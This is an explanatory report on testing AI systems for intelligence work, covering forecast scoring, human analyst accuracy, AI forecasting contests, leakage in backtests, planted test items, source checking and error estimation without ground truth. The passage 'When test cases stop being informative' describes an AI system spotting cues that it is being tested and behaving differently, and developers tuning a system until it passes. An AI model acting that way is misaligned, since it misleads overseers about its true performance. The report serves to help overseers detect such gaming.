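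n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² = 8.30² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 80 per cent chance of detection. The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the gap between the stated probability and the true rate. If the stated probability is 90 per cent, about 20 judgements would be enough to detect a true rate of 70 per cent, but detecting a true rate of 85 per cent would take about 253.

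The formula is an approximation, and misses come in whole numbers. With 69 judgements, an overseer who fails any system with 12 or more misses has a 4 per cent chance of wrongly failing one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 75 per cent chance of catching one that is right 80 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of catching the weaker system to 80 per cent takes 78 judgements, with failure at 13 or more misses.

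As before, the outcomes must be independent of each other. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how a contestant could exploit questions that aren't independent. If 20 questions all depend on one evenly balanced election, the honest forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whoever wins. A contestant who treats one candidate as certain to win scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. This is worse on average, but half the time it will rank first.

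### How accurate human analysts have been

Few intelligence services know how accurate their forecasts have been. The most thorough public study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made by 15 Canadian government analysts between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached probabilities such as 1/10 or 7.5/10 to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged what had happened, and agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 cases that both examined.

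The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94 per cent of them were on the right side of 50 per cent. Uncertainty was 0.240, which means that the events happened about 40 or 60 per cent of the time, so the analysts could not have achieved this score by always saying "no". Their skill score was 1 − 0.074/0.240 = 0.69. The analysts also appeared underconfident, because calibration improved when Mandel and Barnes adjusted the forecasts, for example by moving those of 0.75 up to 0.9. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested this adjustment on the same forecasts, and warned other services not to copy it without first studying their own record.

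One doubt about the 0.69 is that a single base rate for all topics is easy to beat. For example, one published forecast gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Anyone who knows that wars are rare can get that right and gain credit for discrimination. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked for signs that easy topics explained the results, using 3,622 forecasts, and found none. The reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest, and the near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than the others. But they could translate only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers, because the wording of the rest was too vague.

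Vagueness also means that a test has to start with more judgements. The 2014 study began with 3,881 judgements of all kinds, and only 1,562 of them were forecasts with both a number and a clear outcome. At that rate, a service would need about 170 judgements to get 69 it could score. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed roughly a decade of the Canadian work and again found high accuracy, but it also reports a substantial loss of accuracy when users rely on their own interpretation of words like "likely".

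Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, gave a much less flattering picture of American reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several agencies had written together. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The same questions went to an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff trade shares in outcomes for points and the price serves as a probability. The market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.302 on average, and the reports' probabilities by 0.416. Brier scores gave essentially the same result.

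Neither the market nor the reports did well against the base rate. According to the published calibration figures, 18 of the 99 events happened, so a constant forecast of 18 per cent would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. If each forecast is taken as the midpoint of its probability band, the market scored about 0.14 and the reports about 0.22. Readers took the reports to give 24 of the events a chance of around 70 per cent, and 8 of those happened. Part of the overestimate could have arisen because the researchers turned phrases like "widespread violence" into narrower events with a death toll and a deadline. But the error was no smaller on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vague wording.

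Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study's results mostly reflected the five readers' own views. The readers had given their own forecasts before reading each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then drew from the reports. When each reader was scored separately, their own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while the probabilities they drew from the reports did worse, at 0.252. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even without bias, much as anyone's forecast of Toronto's temperatures follows the seasons. They compared each reader's interpretation with other readers' personal views and estimated the share due to bias at about 12 per cent.

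The reply deals fairly well with the correlation, but Mandel is right that the study can't show that crowds beat experts, since five people working alone matched the crowd. The firmer result is that readers interpreted the same prose differently. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. An AI system that writes in the same style will be just as hard to score unless it also records a numerical probability.

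### How accurate AI systems are now

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which models give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, as Epoch AI explains. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases of economic figures, share prices or armed conflicts. The contest compares the models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' score, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match them in November 2026.

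By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in 41 per cent of samples. The p-value was about 0.15 for the other two companies. These values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

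The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts for this statistically. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent added that with so many AI entries, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. The company has an interest in the answer, but both objections are sound.

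Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus meet the first objection, because people and machines answer the same questions over the same period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals still held the top four places in the individual ranking. In the second quarter of 2025, their team had won by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies.

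These results may not apply to an analyst's chatbot, because the leading entries are specialised systems. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general chatbots about six months behind such systems. Many intelligence questions also require conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, and Alexander lists these among the abilities still to be tested.

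The contests also cover only events that become public. A good record on elections and share prices is weak evidence that a model can identify a ship's cargo from a manifest and a few intercepts. There is little public research on such work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened almost 80,000 publications and found 12 that evaluate AI on foreign-policy tasks or close stand-ins for them.

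### How tests on past questions mislead

Outcomes can take months or years to become known, so developers often run a backtest. They give a model information up to some past date and ask it about events that have since happened. The results are misleading if the answers have leaked to the model, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no", because the testers already know the outcome and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known set, and at least 10 per cent in another, could be inferred in this way. A service that tests a model only on closed case files could make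 the same mistake if it usually closes a file when it has cleared the suspect.

Search tools also leak later information, even when restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024, it returned a page supposedly from January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. One remedy is to have models search a fixed collection of documents offline. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15 million documents, and its 1,417 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score.

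A frozen library doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably tell when a fact could first have been known. A published training cutoff is only a guide, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months' margin after it, or using only events after the model's release.

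A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.4 without knowing the outcome, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the improvement that complete knowledge would bring. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this as a general rule for leaks that pull a forecast towards the outcome.

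Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage fails. Testers compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect a leak if the earlier scores are better. But a model also legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, which can raise its earlier scores without any leak. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged them.

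The main remedy is to compare the suspect model with a clean one, which cannot have seen any of the answers but whose knowledge fades in the same way. In an invented example, the suspect model's Brier score is 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it, while the clean model scores 0.17 and 0.19 on the same questions. The clean model's score worsens by 0.02, which measures the normal fading. The suspect model's score worsens by 0.06, so the estimated leak is the remaining 0.04, and its corrected score for the earlier period is 0.16. If the clean model is too weak to show the normal fading, this method will overstate the leak.

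None of this is necessary for forecasts that a service locked in a dated record before the event. Backtests help discard bad systems quickly, but a claim of accuracy should rest on locked forecasts.

### What an overseer can check before the outcome is known

Before an outcome is known, an overseer can check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and of its negation must add up to 1. A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it, so "a missile test by June" can't be more likely than "a missile test by December". The overseer should ask these questions in separate sessions, so that the system can't adjust its second answer to match the first.

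If a system's answers are inconsistent, some consistent set of answers would score better whatever happens. Suppose it gives 0.6 to an attack and, asked separately, 0.6 to no attack. Its two squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not there is an attack, while answers of 0.5 and 0.5 would add up to 0.50. Similarly, if it gives 0.30 to a test by June and 0.20 to a test by December, changing both to 0.25 would lower the total whether the test comes by June, between June and December, or not by December.

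The size of the gap also sets a minimum for the error. If the two answers about the attack add up to 1.2, at least one of them is at least 0.1 too high. Repairing such gaps can help. Mandel and Barnes cite earlier work by Karvetski and colleagues, who improved both calibration and discrimination by adjusting people's estimates to be as consistent as possible. But an overseer needs the raw answers to check for gaps, because a vendor's software can force every pair to add up to 1 without making the system any better informed.

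A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. One system might give a ship a 99 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts and a 1 per cent chance of carrying none, while another gives 1 and 99 per cent. Both pass a consistency check, but one is badly wrong about the cargo.

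## How to test the system on cases with known answers

To measure how often a system correctly identifies a ship's cargo, an overseer needs cases with known answers, because a consistency check can't show what the ship is carrying. These cases can come from closed files, invented files or test items hidden in live work. Where nobody knows the answer, experts can analyse the same file without seeing the system's assessment.

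### Closed files, invented files and second opinions

Closed files contain real evidence, with all its gaps and errors. The Iraqi aluminium tubes would make a good case because investigators later searched the country and could establish what the tubes were for. An overseer could give a system the evidence as it stood in October 2002 and see whether it judges the tubes more likely to be for rockets or centrifuges. But a language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of the tubes, so its answer may come from those accounts instead of the evidence in the file. The overseer can check for this by changing the decisive fact. If the tubes in the altered file fit a centrifuge and no longer fit the rockets, a model that still answers "rockets" is probably repeating what it learned in training.

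Whoever invents a test case knows its full answer, so a system's analysis can be checked against it. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, 10 documents about a fictional terrorist plot and compared its analysis with that of online crowd workers in an earlier study. The workers identified 17 key facts in full detail but reached only 4 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When asked to analyse everything at once, GPT-4 reached 10 hypotheses but mentioned only 6 key facts, none in full detail. When the researchers led it through the task in steps, it found 9 key facts and 3 hypotheses.

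GPT-4 reached more of the right conclusions but gave readers less evidence to check them against, which is a good reason to score evidence and conclusions separately. The result comes from one old model and one plot, so it shows little about current systems.

Invented files also make it easy to repeat a test under different conditions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses synthetic data with built-in answers to measure whether a model reaches the correct conclusion and whether it keeps to it when the framing changes. An overseer could submit a cargo file twice, adding a note the second time that the commander already expects to find weapons. If the note adds no evidence, the model's estimate of the probability of weapons should stay the same. The weakness of invented files is that their writers choose the clues and make sure the case can be solved, which is often not true of real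 cases.

Sometimes the known answer is a number that the tester withholds from the system. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had panels of language models estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hiding one known success rate at a time. Estimates from two leading models correlated strongly with the true rates (0.91 to 0.98). But the panels' plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

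In a blind re-analysis, experts work from the same file as the system and see neither its answer nor each other's. This shows whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but it doesn't establish the truth, since a forged manifest can fool all of them. Anyone who compares the answers afterwards should not know which one came from a machine. *Before the Action* (2026) follows this rule in a contest where 15 models propose hypotheses for 988 cases. The contest includes an anonymous reference answer drawn from the source material, and another model picks the winners. A win means that the judge preferred a set of hypotheses, which may still be false.

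### Planted test items: the airport model

Guns and bombs turn up so rarely in real luggage that airports can't use them to measure a screener's performance. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds the X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual whether the bag needs a search, and the software records the hit rate (the share of projected weapons the screener catches). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

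Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 and 90 per cent. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images for realism. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase.

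Unrealistic images can inflate the hit rate. If screeners caught them all, their hit rate on the realistic images would be (0.88 − 0.34)/0.66, or 82 per cent.

A screener who sends every bag for a search will have a perfect hit rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* therefore distinguishes four outcomes, because a decision can be right or wrong about a bag with a threat and right or wrong about a harmless one. An overseer needs to know how often the screener is right about each kind of bag.

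The same method works for an AI system that reads cargo manifests. In an invented example, an overseer adds 200 fictional smuggling manifests to 50,000 real ones. The system flags 176 of the 200, a hit rate of 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 83 to 92. It also flags 2,500 of the real manifests. If one real ship in 10,000 carries weapons parts, at most about 5 of those 2,500 flags are correct, so the false-alarm rate is very close to 5 per cent.

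Planted intelligence is more dangerous than a planted X-ray image because a false report can spread beyond the test and could cause another false alarm about a ship. Someone outside the analytic team should keep a sealed list of the test items, withdraw each one before anyone can act on it, and delete them all from the archive and any future training data.

An overseer can also plant false reports to see whether the system treats them as genuine. Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested a detection tool on 150 reports about hacking threats, some authentic, some written by a language model and some a mixture of the two. The tool did well overall but was much better at spotting fully invented reports than partly altered ones. A realistic test should therefore include genuine reports with one important detail changed.

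Planted items can measure only how well a system detects threats that the tester thought of. A system that catches 88 per cent of fictional smugglers may miss every real one who uses a new method.

### How to check a report claim by claim

A checker can compare a written assessment with its sources even when nobody knows the truth. The first step is to split the text into individual claims. "The ship left on 3 May with pump parts for a military buyer" contains three: the date, the cargo and the buyer. For each claim, the checker finds the passage that is supposed to support it, using the original document rather than a summary. The checker then labels the claim supported, contradicted or, if the sources neither support nor contradict it, unsupported.

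Whether a claim is true is a separate question, as in this invented case where inspectors later open the hold and question the crew:

| Claim in the report | What the file contains | Source check | What inspectors find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manifest lists pump parts | A manifest listing pump parts | Supported | True |
| The crates hold pump parts | The same manifest, which is forged | Supported | False |
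| The captain has smuggled before | Nothing about the captain's past | Unsupported | True |
| The ship left on 3 May | A port log dated 5 May | Contradicted | False |

The second claim shows that source checking can establish whether the report matches the file, but not whether the file is accurate. The third claim was right either by luck or because the model had retained something from its training, and a reader could not tell which.

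A full report might contain 20 claims, of which 14 are supported, 4 unsupported and 2 contradicted. The overseer should report both error rates, 20 per cent unsupported and 10 per cent contradicted, and mark the claims on which the main judgement depends, because one unsupported claim about the cargo matters more than three about the weather. The checker should also list the important facts in the file and look for them in the report, since a report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

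A low error rate per claim can still leave many reports with at least one error. If 4 per cent of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, a report with 20 claims has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.96^20).

Before relying on an automatic checker, such as another language model, an overseer should test it on some claims with known errors. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade threat reports. After two rounds of corrections by experts on about 100 examples, the model agreed with the experts more than 95 per cent of the time. But in *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked whether items it had extracted from a report belonged to the incident in question. It accepted 93.3 per cent of the correct items and 92.5 per cent of the incorrect ones that the report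 mentioned, so its approval barely helped to separate the two. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did better, accepting 87.1 and 50.1 per cent respectively.

The test should also include questions that the file can't answer, because some leading models tend to guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

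These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not of all questions. If two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, one with a rate of 59 per cent will answer about 18 of the other 30 wrongly, and one with a rate of 4 per cent about 1. The questions also test what a model remembers, so the rates may be different when it has a case file to read.

### How AI has done on intelligence-like work

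Results depend heavily on the kind of test. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. It did far worse on CyberThreat-Eval, which Chen and colleagues built from the daily work of threat analysts at Microsoft.

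One task in CyberThreat-Eval was to decide which news articles deserved an analyst's attention. Of the four models, o3-mini had the highest precision, with 40 per cent of the articles it selected deserving attention. Its recall was 91 per cent, meaning it found 91 per cent of the articles that deserved attention. Those rates correspond to 226 selected articles, of which 90 deserved attention, and 9 that it missed. When o3-mini described the groups behind the attacks, its text scored 4.75 out of 5 for clarity, 3.66 for accuracy and 2.97 for citing sources. Chen and colleagues also show a model presenting the identifier of a software change as the fingerprint of a malicious file, which could send an analyst looking for malware that doesn't exist.

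*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) is the best-known critical study. Earlier papers had reported precision of 83 to 97 per cent, but on sentences and paragraphs of 18 to 106 words. This study tested three models from 2024 on 350 real reports, which averaged 3,009 words. The models had to extract the hacking group, the start of the campaign, the software vulnerabilities it exploited and the method of attack. They named the right group 87 to 89 per cent of the time. For vulnerabilities, their precision was 67 to 72 per cent, and they missed 10 to 13 per cent of those in the answer key.

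Mezzi and colleagues also called the models inconsistent and overconfident. The charge of inconsistency is weak for this task, because scores varied by no more than 2 percentage points when they ran the same prompts ten times. The missed vulnerabilities are a more serious problem, since a company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. Further training on examples didn't reliably help either. It improved one model's results on attack methods but cut GPT-4o's score for naming groups from 87 to 68 per cent.

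In October 2026, Qian tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on the same collection. Precision on vulnerabilities was only 6 to 7 per cent, about a tenth of the earlier figure, but the two aren't comparable because Qian used a different counting rule. The answer key listed only the main vulnerabilities in each attack, at most two per report, while GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15. A model that names 15 vulnerabilities, only one of which is in the key, has a precision of 7 per cent, even if the report mentions all 15.

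Most of the errors were things that the reports mentioned. Qian estimates that about two thirds were background, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack, and a fifth were relevant items that the answer key left out. Only about 1 per cent had no support in the text. Language models did the labelling, which weakens the estimate, but Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had also argued, using labels checked by people, that invention is not the main problem. They blamed evidence that is tangled, scattered and quick to go out of date. Checking only whether an item appears in the source would miss most of the errors Qian found, so the checker also has to establish whether the passage is about this case.

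Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, tying a fake vulnerability to the attack. The two cheaper models accepted the false link in 96 and 100 per cent of cases. A careful human with only that report might have done the same, so this mainly shows that extracting a claim doesn't verify it. The errors were harder to excuse when the added sentence explicitly said the vulnerability was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked it to the attack 27 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 4.5 per cent of the time.

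Analysts use structured techniques to guard against bias, but working through them as a group takes a long time. For *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) built a team of AI agents to act as intelligence analysts and answered the title's question with "Apparently Not". This was one person's weekend project, so it is weak evidence about other systems.

Some tests have no ground truth. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, asked eight models to assign threat levels to incidents from public feeds on MISP, a platform for sharing threat data. The models did poorly until the researchers trained them on examples, and even then their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only 0.40 to 0.58. On MISP, whoever files an incident also chooses its threat level, so a low score may result from the model's mistakes or from the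 contributors'.

The evidence is thin overall. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, more than 20 of which named hallucination as a concern, but only one had measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made unsupported claims. It reported 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. On foreign policy, Pozniak and Sania found only 12 relevant papers among 79,954. Five evaluated AI on real-world statecraft, and seven used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. The search may have missed some tests, because it screened mainly titles and abstracts and governments may have kept theirs secret. Pozniak and Sania recommend testing small, well-defined tasks, such as whether a system cites its evidence accurately, because there is no agreed measure of skill at foreign policy.

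### Why a well-argued report can score highly and be false

US intelligence officials grade reports with a rating scale based on Directive 203. For most standards, such as describing sources or considering alternatives, a reviewer chooses between "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted these standards for evaluating AI systems.

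Reviewers often disagree about the grades. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) trained 15 people with experience of marking essays, then had them all grade the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was only 0.37 for a single reviewer, but 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the standard on visual material raised the figure for three reviewers to 0.76. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three reviewers per report.

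Reviewers' agreement on a report's quality is not evidence that the report is true. Reviewers grade the standard "makes accurate judgments and assessments" as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", and these grades describe how plainly the report states its judgement. A reviewer who doesn't know what happened can therefore give a false report full marks, even on this standard.

Language models make this gap more dangerous. Good structure and clear prose used to take effort, so readers could treat them as a sign that an analyst had done the work, but a model can produce them without that work. A service can test whether high marks predict accuracy by grading reports on cases with known answers. If reports marked "excellent" are right no more often than those marked "fair", the marks measure writing and reasoning but can't help a commander decide which report to believe.

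### When test cases stop being informative

A test case loses its value once the system or its developers have seen the answer. The case may have entered the training data, or developers may have adjusted the system after each run until it passed. To detect this, an overseer can keep writing new cases of the same kind and difficulty. If a system gets 90 of 100 old cases right but only 75 of 100 new ones, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests, and the lower score is the better guide to its performance. The overseer should send each new case to the vendor's system through an account that doesn't store the file, and should never send the answer key.

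A system can also behave differently when it detects a test. Airport screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some planted images looked unrealistic, and a screener who learns to look for odd images may get better at spotting fakes but not real guns. A language model might likewise respond to cues such as unusually tidy spelling in invented manifests, or a request for a probability at the end of every test file, by analysing test cases more thoroughly.

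An overseer can check for such clues before the test. In this example, a person or another model sees 100 pairs of manifests, one planted and one real in each pair, and tries to pick out the planted one. Someone who guessed would get about 50 right on average, and would get 60 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time. If the score is 60 or higher, the planted manifests probably look different from the real ones, and the overseer should rewrite them before giving them to the system.

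## How to estimate error rates when true answers are few or missing

Closed files and planted items test a system on cases with known answers, but nobody knows the answers to most of the cases it handles in daily work. Doctors and ecologists have long had the same problem, because some diseases have no perfect test and nobody can count every fish in a lake. Statisticians have given them ways to estimate error rates from patterns of agreement or from a few verified cases. The methods that use agreement alone assume that errors are independent, which is usually false for language models.

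### How agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect medical tests by giving both to two groups of patients with different rates of disease. The method can also be used on systems that look for smugglers. In an invented example, one system reads cargo manifests and another studies ship movements. Both assess the same 2,000 ships, 1,000 at an eastern port and 1,000 at a western port, and nobody searches any of them.

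| Result | Eastern port | Western port |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems flag the ship | 300 | 90 |
| Only the manifest system flags it | 120 | 90 |
| Only the movement system flags it | 140 | 170 |
| Neither flags it | 440 | 650 |

The six unknowns are the smuggling rate at each port and each system's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Each port supplies three independent counts, because the fourth follows from the total, so the two ports give six equations.

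1. The manifest system flags 42 per cent of ships in the east and 18 per cent in the west, a gap of 0.24. The gap for the movement system is 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18. Each gap equals the difference between the two smuggling rates, multiplied by the system's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate.
2. If the flags were unrelated, both systems would flag 0.42 × 0.44 of the eastern ships. The actual share is higher by 0.30 − 0.1848 = 0.1152. In the west the excess is 0.09 − 0.0468 = 0.0432. With independent errors, this excess arises only because both systems respond to real smuggling. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the port's smuggling rate, multiplied by each system's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate.
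3. Dividing each excess by the product of the two gaps (0.24 × 0.18 = 0.0432) removes the systems' unknown rates. If d is the difference between the smuggling rates, p(1 − p) is 2.67d² in the east and d² in the west. The solution is d = 0.30, with smuggling rates of 40 and 10 per cent.
4. The manifest system's hit rate therefore exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. Its false-alarm rate is 0.42 − 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.10, and its hit rate is 0.90. The same steps give the movement system 0.20 and 0.80.

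The equations also have a mirror solution, in which the smuggling rates are 60 and 90 per cent and both systems do worse than guessing. The overseer has to use other knowledge to rule it out.

The method makes three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out for tests on animals. The rate of smuggling must differ between the ports. Each system must be as accurate at one port as at the other, which it would not be if smugglers at one port were better forgers. The two systems' errors must also be independent among smuggling ships and among innocent ones. For example, when one system raises a false alarm about an innocent ship, the other must not become more likely to do the same.

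Suppose instead that the systems share many of their false alarms. The share of innocent ships wrongly flagged by both rises from 2 to 8 per cent, although each system's own error rates are unchanged. The number of ships that both flag rises to 336 in the east and 144 in the west. The calculation then gives a false-alarm rate of zero for the manifest system and doubles the estimated western smuggling rate to 20 per cent. These wrong answers reproduce the counts exactly, so the overseer could not detect the errors from the table.

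Medical researchers often know in advance which tests will share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluated four tests on sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the model included terms for dependence between them. Two language models that read the same manifest can also be expected to share errors.

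*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method for several judges that needs only one group of cases. Suppose three systems each say whether a case is a threat. Software starts with a guess, for example that half the cases are threats and each system is right 80 per cent of the time. It then calculates the probability that a case with two "yes" answers and one "no" is a threat. A threat would produce those answers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a harmless case with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the probability of a threat is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.80.

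After doing this for every case, the software recalculates the base rate and each system's error rates, counting this case as 0.8 of a threat and 0.2 of a harmless case. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. A system that often disagrees with the others ends up with a low estimated accuracy, so if two of the three systems share a mistake, the method penalises the one that was right.

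Two judges and one group of cases supply only three independent counts, which is too few to estimate five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without independence, any base rate from 0 to 100 per cent can fit the same answers, even when the models agree. They narrow this range by adding outside evidence of accuracy. Suppose verified cases show that a system catches at least 80 per cent of threats and clears at least 90 per cent of harmless cases. If it flags 20 per cent of new cases, the base rate must lie between (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/0.90 = 11 per cent and 0.20/0.80 = 25 per cent. This calculation doesn't assume independence, but it does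 assume that the system is at least as accurate on the new cases.

### How two searches can show what both missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and tagging some animals, then counting how many in a later catch have tags. Epidemiologists apply the same method to overlapping patient lists, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains.

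Suppose one search finds 60 threats, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The first search found 30 of the second search's 50 threats, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all threats, its 60 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different threats out of an estimated total of about 100, so they missed about 20. A common correction for small samples gives a total of 99, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 84 to 115, so the number missed could be from about 4 to 35.

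The calculation assumes that every find is real. If 10 of the first search's 60 finds were false alarms that the second search did not repeat, the estimated total should be 50 × 50 / 30, or about 83. It also assumes that analysts can recognise when both searches have found the same threat, perhaps under different names, and that the set of threats does not change between searches.

The searches must also be independent. The following table shows what happens when they aren't, assuming the true number of threats is 100 and the searches again find 60 and 50.

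| How the searches are related | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second avoids cases the first covered | 15 | 200 | 105 | 5 |
| They are independent | 30 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| The second follows the first's leads | 45 | 67 | 2 | 35 |

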